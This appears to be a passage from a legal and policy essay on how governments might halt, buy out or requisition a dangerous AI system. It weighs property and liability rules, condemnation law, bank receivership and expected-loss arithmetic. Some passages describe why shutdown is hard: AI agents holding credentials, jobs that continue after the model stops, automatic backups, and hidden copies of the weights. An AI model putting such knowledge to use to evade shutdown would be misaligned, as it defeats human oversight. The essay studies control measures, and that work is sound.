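| Risk of abuse | High, because it costs officials so little: the gold mines stayed shut after a review found few benefits | Lower if courts act quickly, as they did over the steel mills | Low if the owner can really refuse, which is doubtful when officials threaten export controls, as Emil Michael did |

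A halt order is attractive mainly because of its low cost, but as we saw with the gold mines, the low cost is also the main reason to worry about it. A government could combine routes by ordering a halt first and then taking a month to negotiate over the weights.

### Consent, court-set prices and holdouts

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) is the best-known account in legal theory of the choice between buying and taking. It describes how the law protects a right once it has decided who holds it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy the right by paying a price that a public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more.

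The same house can come under both a property rule and a liability rule. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, while a government that needs the land for a road can take it and pay what a court decides. A negotiated buyout of an AI company follows the property rule, and a requisition follows the liability rule.

Calabresi and Melamed explain the advantage of a liability rule with an invented tract of land called Guidacres. A thousand people each own one parcel, which they value at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park, or $10 million in all. A sale at any total between those figures would benefit everyone. But each owner can guess that the town has up to $2 million to spare and may demand more than $10,000 to get a share of it. If enough owners become holdouts in this way, the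 total price rises above $10 million and the town gives up. Holding out no longer works if a court can value the parcels at $8,000 each and order the transfer.

An AI company is a single seller, but it can hold out for a similar reason, since the government cannot buy the same dangerous model from anyone else. The more harm the model could do, the more the government should be willing to pay to stop it, and the company knows this. The problem is closer to Guidacres if several developers have comparable systems. Suppose five do, and the public is safe only if all five stop. Buying out four achieves little, so each company has a reason to wait to sell last.

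Buyers can be dishonest too. In the Guidacres example, some residents might claim not to want a park, hoping that others will pay for it. Governments could do the same in a buyout of a dangerous AI system. If shutting it down protects every country, each has a reason to let another pay.

A halt order without compensation raises the earlier question of who holds the right. It treats the public as entitled to be free of the danger, so the company has nothing to sell. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when it is unclear whether an activity is worth its social cost, the law should put that cost on whoever is best placed to weigh it against the activity's benefits. That would normally be the developer, which built the model and could have tested it. They also describe an intermediate rule for pollution, under which neighbours may stop a polluter but must compensate it. A halt order with compensation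 would work the same way. Compensation would also have met Justice Harlan's objection that a few gold miners had borne a cost for the whole country.

A serious weakness of the liability rule is that market value leaves out what a property is worth to its owner. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a court can hardly do better, because it cannot easily tell whether an owner who asks for more than the neighbours accepted is bluffing or loves the place. The founder of an AI company might honestly believe that it will be worth ten times its current price, and so have a strong reason to resist the takeover even if the court's price was fair by any ordinary standard.

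### What a willing seller can offer

In *A clear view of the Cathedral*, Epstein (1997) answered Calabresi and Melamed by defending property rules as the dominant form of protection. He argues that people should normally need an owner's consent to take property. The practical case for consent is unusually strong for an AI company because much of what the government needs is knowledge held by the staff.

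A willing company can tell officials where its engineers sent copies of the model and which outside accounts the model can use. It can also ask its cloud suppliers to search their systems, and keep its engineers on the payroll until the work is finished.

A contract can also reward honesty over time. Suppose the government agrees to pay $20 billion for a system, half on signing and half two years later. If an undisclosed copy appears before the second payment, the company forfeits that payment. The government could offer engineers bonuses on similar terms. A court setting compensation for a requisition has no comparable way to tie the price to cooperation, because no one has promised to cooperate.

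This arrangement works only if someone would notice a hidden copy. A seller could keep one on a portable drive and wait two years before using it, and Barnett's work suggests that no inspection could currently rule this out. Payment makes concealment more expensive, but a company that expected a huge advantage from keeping its best model might still take the risk.

An agreed sale should also mean less litigation, since a seller normally gives up its claims in return for the price. A compulsory taking can be slow even for ordinary property. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kirby Forest Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1984), the government wanted about 2,176 acres of Texas timberland for a nature preserve and sued in August 1978 after talks to buy it failed. A commission valued the land at $2,331,202, but the government did not pay and take title until March 1982. In 1984 the case was still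 going back to a lower court for a new valuation. Timberland is far easier to price than an AI model, because other people buy and sell it.

A 1970 law directs federal agencies to try to negotiate before they condemn land. In the Kirby case, the owner had voluntarily stopped logging in 1967, under a moratorium declared by its trade association, and did not resume during the dispute. The company was not paid for waiting. The justices thought that if it had tried to develop the land, the government would probably have taken it immediately. Negotiations can therefore last for years without the property being destroyed, provided that the owner leaves it alone and the government can take it quickly if necessary. An AI company that kept its model running during the talks would not meet the first condition.

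### Title on the day of filing

The faster power in the Kirby case came from the Declaration of Taking Act, which Congress passed in 1931 so that work on public buildings could begin sooner and create jobs during the Depression. The Act lets the government become the owner on the day it files the papers, whereas in an ordinary condemnation a court first sets the price and the government then decides whether to buy.

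Officials start a condemnation case and file a signed declaration that states the legal authority for the taking and the public use, identifies the land, and includes a plan of it and an estimate of just compensation. When the government pays the estimate into court, it gains title and the owner gains a right to compensation. The judge can decide when and on what terms the occupants must leave, but an appeal does not delay the transfer of title. If officials deposit $3 billion for a data centre and the court later awards $5 billion, the government owes the other $2 billion plus interest.

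The government cannot easily reverse this step, which the Act describes as "irrevocably committing the United States" to pay the final award, whatever the amount. The head of the agency must therefore believe that the award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set on the price. This discourages careless takings, but it is also a problem for officials who suspect they may be acting on a false alarm.

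The Act does not itself supply the power to take property. The U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023) lets an officer condemn real estate for a public use if another law authorises the officer to acquire it. Congress has not authorised any officer to acquire AI companies' real estate in order to stop their models. The 1931 procedure also covers only land and rights in land. It could transfer a data centre's site and building, but probably not movable servers, and certainly not a copy of the weights on a server that another company owns.

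Congress could pass a similar law for computers and model weights, or take a particular system directly by statute. It has occasionally done this with land that it thought someone was about to damage. The law that created Redwood National Park, for example, transferred the land within the park's boundaries to the United States on the day of enactment and left payment for later. A "legislative taking" of this kind would answer the objection that defeated Truman. Congress might pass it in a day, as Parliament did with the British Steel law, or take a year.

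Officials could also enter the premises and let the owner sue. In *United States v. Dow* (1958, FindLaw), the government took possession of land in 1943 and filed its declaration of taking later. The Supreme Court dated the taking from the entry. For an AI company whose value can change by billions of dollars in a month, the date could matter more than any other part of the valuation. An early entry would fix the price before customers and staff had time to leave.

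### Bank receivership

American bank regulators have much more practice at sudden takeovers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, usually becomes the receiver of a failed bank, which means it takes over the bank's affairs and sells or closes the business. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, it first takes custody of the bank's premises, records, loans and other assets, then works with the bank's employees to bring the accounts up to date. It can transfer the business to another bank without the consent of any court or contractual partner, and courts generally cannot block it with an injunction. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can move the business into a temporary "bridge" bank.

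The guide *Bank failures and resolution* describes the usual timetable. Regulators close a bank on a Friday evening, the receiver's team takes stock over the weekend, and the bank reopens under new ownership on Monday morning. The weekend gives officials time to work while customers are not making transactions.

The takeover looks sudden to customers because officials have prepared for it in private. If a bank is running short of capital, the FDIC may have up to about 90 days to prepare. It sends staff to the bank, collects details of the bank's computer systems and contracts, and invites other banks to inspect the failing bank's records in a secure online data room. A run on deposits leaves much less time.

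Large banks have to prepare before anything has gone wrong. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, explains that banks with at least $50 billion in assets must file information to help the FDIC handle their failure, and those with $100 billion or more must submit detailed plans. In 2026 the FDIC planned to test how quickly some of them could fill a data room, giving about 30 days' notice each time. It had learned from the bank failures of spring 2023 that a quick sale depends on having this information ready.

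The same approach could be useful for AI. A developer could keep an up-to-date list of every place that holds its weights, the cloud accounts that can run them, the staff who can shut them down and the order in which to do it. Officials could then test the list before an emergency by asking the developer to find every copy of one harmless model within a day.

Taking over a failing bank differs from stopping an AI system in the reasons for intervening and in what happens afterwards. Regulators can measure a bank's capital, and generally have to act within 90 days if tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of assets or less. There is no equally accepted measure of how dangerous an AI model is. A failed bank's shareholders are also paid last and have usually lost most of their investment already, while a dangerous AI company may be solvent and extremely valuable. The FDIC looks for a buyer that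 will keep serving the bank's customers, but a government that wanted a model to stay off would have no such buyer to pay the former owners, and would have less work to offer the staff.

### Sixty days of bargaining: a worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that the company keeps it running while it negotiates a sale. The chance of getting through one day safely is 99.9 per cent. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of harm over *n* days is:

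chance of harm = 1 − (1 − daily chance)ⁿ

If the system has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of causing a $1 trillion loss, the chance over 60 days of bargaining is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8 per cent, and the expected loss is about $58 billion. If officials could seize the system and shut it down in two days, the expected loss would be about $2 billion. Bargaining would have to save the government about $56 billion to justify the delay.

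The result depends heavily on the daily chance, which nobody can measure directly:

| Daily chance of harm | Chance over 60 days | Expected loss over 60 days | Expected loss over 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.06% | $0.6 billion | $0.02 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | $6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | $58 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | 45% | $453 billion | $20 billion |

If the risk of harm is 0.001 per cent a day, two months of talks add less than $1 billion in expected harm, and the company's cooperation could easily be worth that much. Almost any delay is indefensible if the risk is 1 per cent a day.

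The example so far assumes that a seizure works, but it might drive away the people who know how to shut the system down safely. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* gives reasons why their knowledge would matter. An AI agent may hold passwords for other systems and may have started jobs there that can continue after the model stops. A service that runs in several regions can also shift its traffic when one data centre goes offline, and backup copies may start automatically.

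If the engineers resigned in protest, officials would have to manage without them. If this created a 10 per cent chance that the shutdown would fail and the $1 trillion harm would follow, the expected loss from the seizure would rise to about $102 billion. Bargaining for 60 days would then be safer, as long as it kept the engineers and led to a successful shutdown. The two routes are equally risky when losing the engineers adds about a 5.6 per cent chance of failure, which is the chance of the harm occurring during the 58 extra days that bargaining takes.

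For a system with a daily chance of 0.01 per cent, the break-even point is only about 0.6 per cent, so even a small loss of expertise would outweigh the benefit of speed. The argument for seizure is strongest when a system is very dangerous from day to day and simple to switch off, and weakest when its danger is slow and only a few people understand how it operates.

If the government can order a halt before it starts bargaining, that would be better than either of these options. Suppose the halt ends public access and most internal use, removing 95 per cent of the daily danger. With the original risk of 0.1 per cent a day, 60 days of talks would then carry about a 0.3 per cent chance of harm, or $3 billion in expected loss. That is close to the expected loss with an immediate and successful seizure, and the engineers would have much less reason to leave.

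### What a court would pay for a dangerous system

If the government did take the weights, a court would start from their market value on the day of the taking. It would not consider how much the government was willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe, just as the owner of the only possible runway site gets the ordinary price of a field. In the worked example, avoiding two months of danger is worth about $58 billion to the public, and a company negotiating a buyout could try to charge for most of that. The main financial advantage of a requisition over a buyout is that the court's price would exclude this bargaining power.

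The court would have to imagine an informed buyer who planned to use the model lawfully. That buyer would want to know what the danger was, whether it could be fixed and how likely regulators were to ban the model. Suppose the model would be worth $40 billion if its owner could sell it freely and nothing if the government banned it. A buyer who saw a 70 per cent chance of a lawful ban would pay about $12 billion. If strong evidence of danger raised that chance to 95 per cent, the price would fall to $2 billion.

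A danger that engineers could fix would reduce the price much less. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the technique that had worried officials in June 2026, and a buyer would have deducted only the cost of the repair and the lost sales. Some flaws might make a model more valuable to criminals or a hostile state, but a court would have no reason to count what they would pay, since the owner could not lawfully sell to them.

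If officials halted the model before taking the weights, the two sides could dispute whether the halt was a safety measure or a step towards a cheaper takeover. In *Kirby*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that legitimate government action that lowers land's market value is not normally a taking. That would help a government that had halted the model for good reasons. But the Court expressly left open how to value land that the government's own activities had damaged during the case.

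The price also depends on what the government takes. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to compensate owners for a business they had lost when the government took their land. The law authorised officials to take land, not businesses, and any destruction of the business was an unintended result. A government that condemned a data centre might similarly owe only the price of the building and land, even if the developer's income collapsed. This argument would be harder to make if the government took the model weights, because customers pay to use them.

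If the price of a buyout rises with the danger, a company that builds a reckless system could earn more than one that builds a safe one. The court's approach avoids most of this problem, because a lawful buyer pays less for a model that is likely to be banned. But a developer that discovers a danger and expects to lose everything without compensation has a reason not to tell anyone, so a government might sensibly offer a better price to a company that reports its own model.

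### A combined route

A government could use a halt order for speed, a negotiated deal for the company's help, and a court-set price if the talks failed. The steps might look like this:

1. **Halt:** officials order the company to stop the system within hours, with an order that expires after a few weeks.
2. **Secure the weights:** over the following days, the company lists every copy, and officials or an independent custodian seal the important ones.
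3. **Bargain:** the two sides have 30 days to agree on a repair, a sale or a permanent closure.
4. **Take and price:** if they fail, the government files a declaration, deposits its estimate and takes the system, and a court later decides the full amount.

Stopping an AI system needs action beyond one building. A-Team Insight recommends measures such as cancelling the system's credentials, freezing its queued tasks and cutting its access to outside tools, while preserving evidence of what the system has done. Turning off an entire data centre could harm its other customers, including banks that rely on it to settle trades. A company that had practised the narrower measures could avoid that harm.

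The deadline changes the bargaining. If the staff's help would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it is worth $10 billion on the earlier figures. For the $12 billion model, the government would then gain from any deal below $22 billion, and the company from any deal above the $12 billion it could expect in court, so they should be able to agree on a price in between. Without the power to take the system, the government might face a demand for $50 billion and have no good way to respond.

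American law does not provide this sequence. The June 2026 order showed that officials can obtain a quick halt under export law, but it stretched that law and did not reach the weights. A President who added the missing steps on his own authority would risk the same defeat as Truman. Congress would need to authorise the halt, the search for copies and the taking, and extend something like the 1931 procedure to weights and machines.

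*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should build this capacity before they need it, because hiring experts and designing lawful powers can take years. It calls for reporting requirements, outside audits and rules that apply only after a specified trigger. It also favours legal protection for AI workers who report serious dangers, even when the company has broken no law. This would be particularly useful in the second step, since an engineer who knew about a hidden copy could save officials months of searching.

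Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency. They seem right about the search for copies, since a good list of them makes raids less necessary. Their claim is less certain for the decision to halt the system, because officials who receive more warnings may find more reasons to intervene.

Securing the copies would remain the weakest step, especially abroad. The threat of a taking could make it harder, since a founder who expected to lose the company in 30 days could use that time to hide its most valuable file. The sealing should therefore happen in the first few days, before the two sides begin to argue about money.

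### False alarms and political misuse

Most alarms could be false even if the test behind them was quite accurate. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50 models. Only 9 of the 59 flagged models, about 15 per cent, are dangerous. Halting all 59 for a few days of further testing might still be sensible, but taking them permanently would be a very expensive mistake.

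Even a temporary halt can cost more than it saves. If suspending a model costs the company and its customers $100 million a day, a 60-day halt costs $6 billion. On the earlier assumptions, the halt prevents about $55 billion of expected harm if the daily risk is 0.1 per cent, but only $5.7 billion if it is 0.01 per cent. Officials deciding in one afternoon would be very unlikely to know which risk figure was closer to the truth.

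The June episode shows how poor the evidence for such a decision can be. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that the government acted on one technology company's claims about another without any trusted way to check them. He proposes a permanent agency that would review the security of advanced models, using the same process for every developer. It would have its own emergency powers and safeguards against political and industry influence. He argues that companies and politicians can already capture the present arrangement, in reply to the concern that they would capture such an agency.

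A standing agency would probably make better decisions than a few senior officials acting in a hurry, but only if companies could see the rules. As Conner points out, it was still unclear in October 2026 which models the administration's unpublished testing framework covered. A developer that does not know what triggers a halt cannot prepare for one, and a court would find it hard to tell whether officials had treated two companies differently.

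Political misuse would be more dangerous in the later steps, because the government could end up with a working copy of the model. Officials who wanted a model without its developer's restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Claude, could declare a safety emergency, secure the weights and then run the model themselves. To prevent this, the law could require an independent custodian to hold the sealed copies in encrypted form, which could be opened only with two separate keys, one held by the company and one by a court. It could also ban any use of a model the government had taken on safety grounds, unless Congress voted to allow it.

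Compensation could discourage both careless and dishonest halts. The government might owe nothing for the first two weeks, so officials could act without worrying about the budget. After that, it could owe a daily sum unless an independent reviewer confirmed the danger. Under such a rule, the War Production Board would have had to keep paying for the closed gold mines. The rule would work less well against a President who cared more about punishing a company than about the cost, since the money would come from taxpayers. In that case, the company would still need a judge who could lift the order within days.
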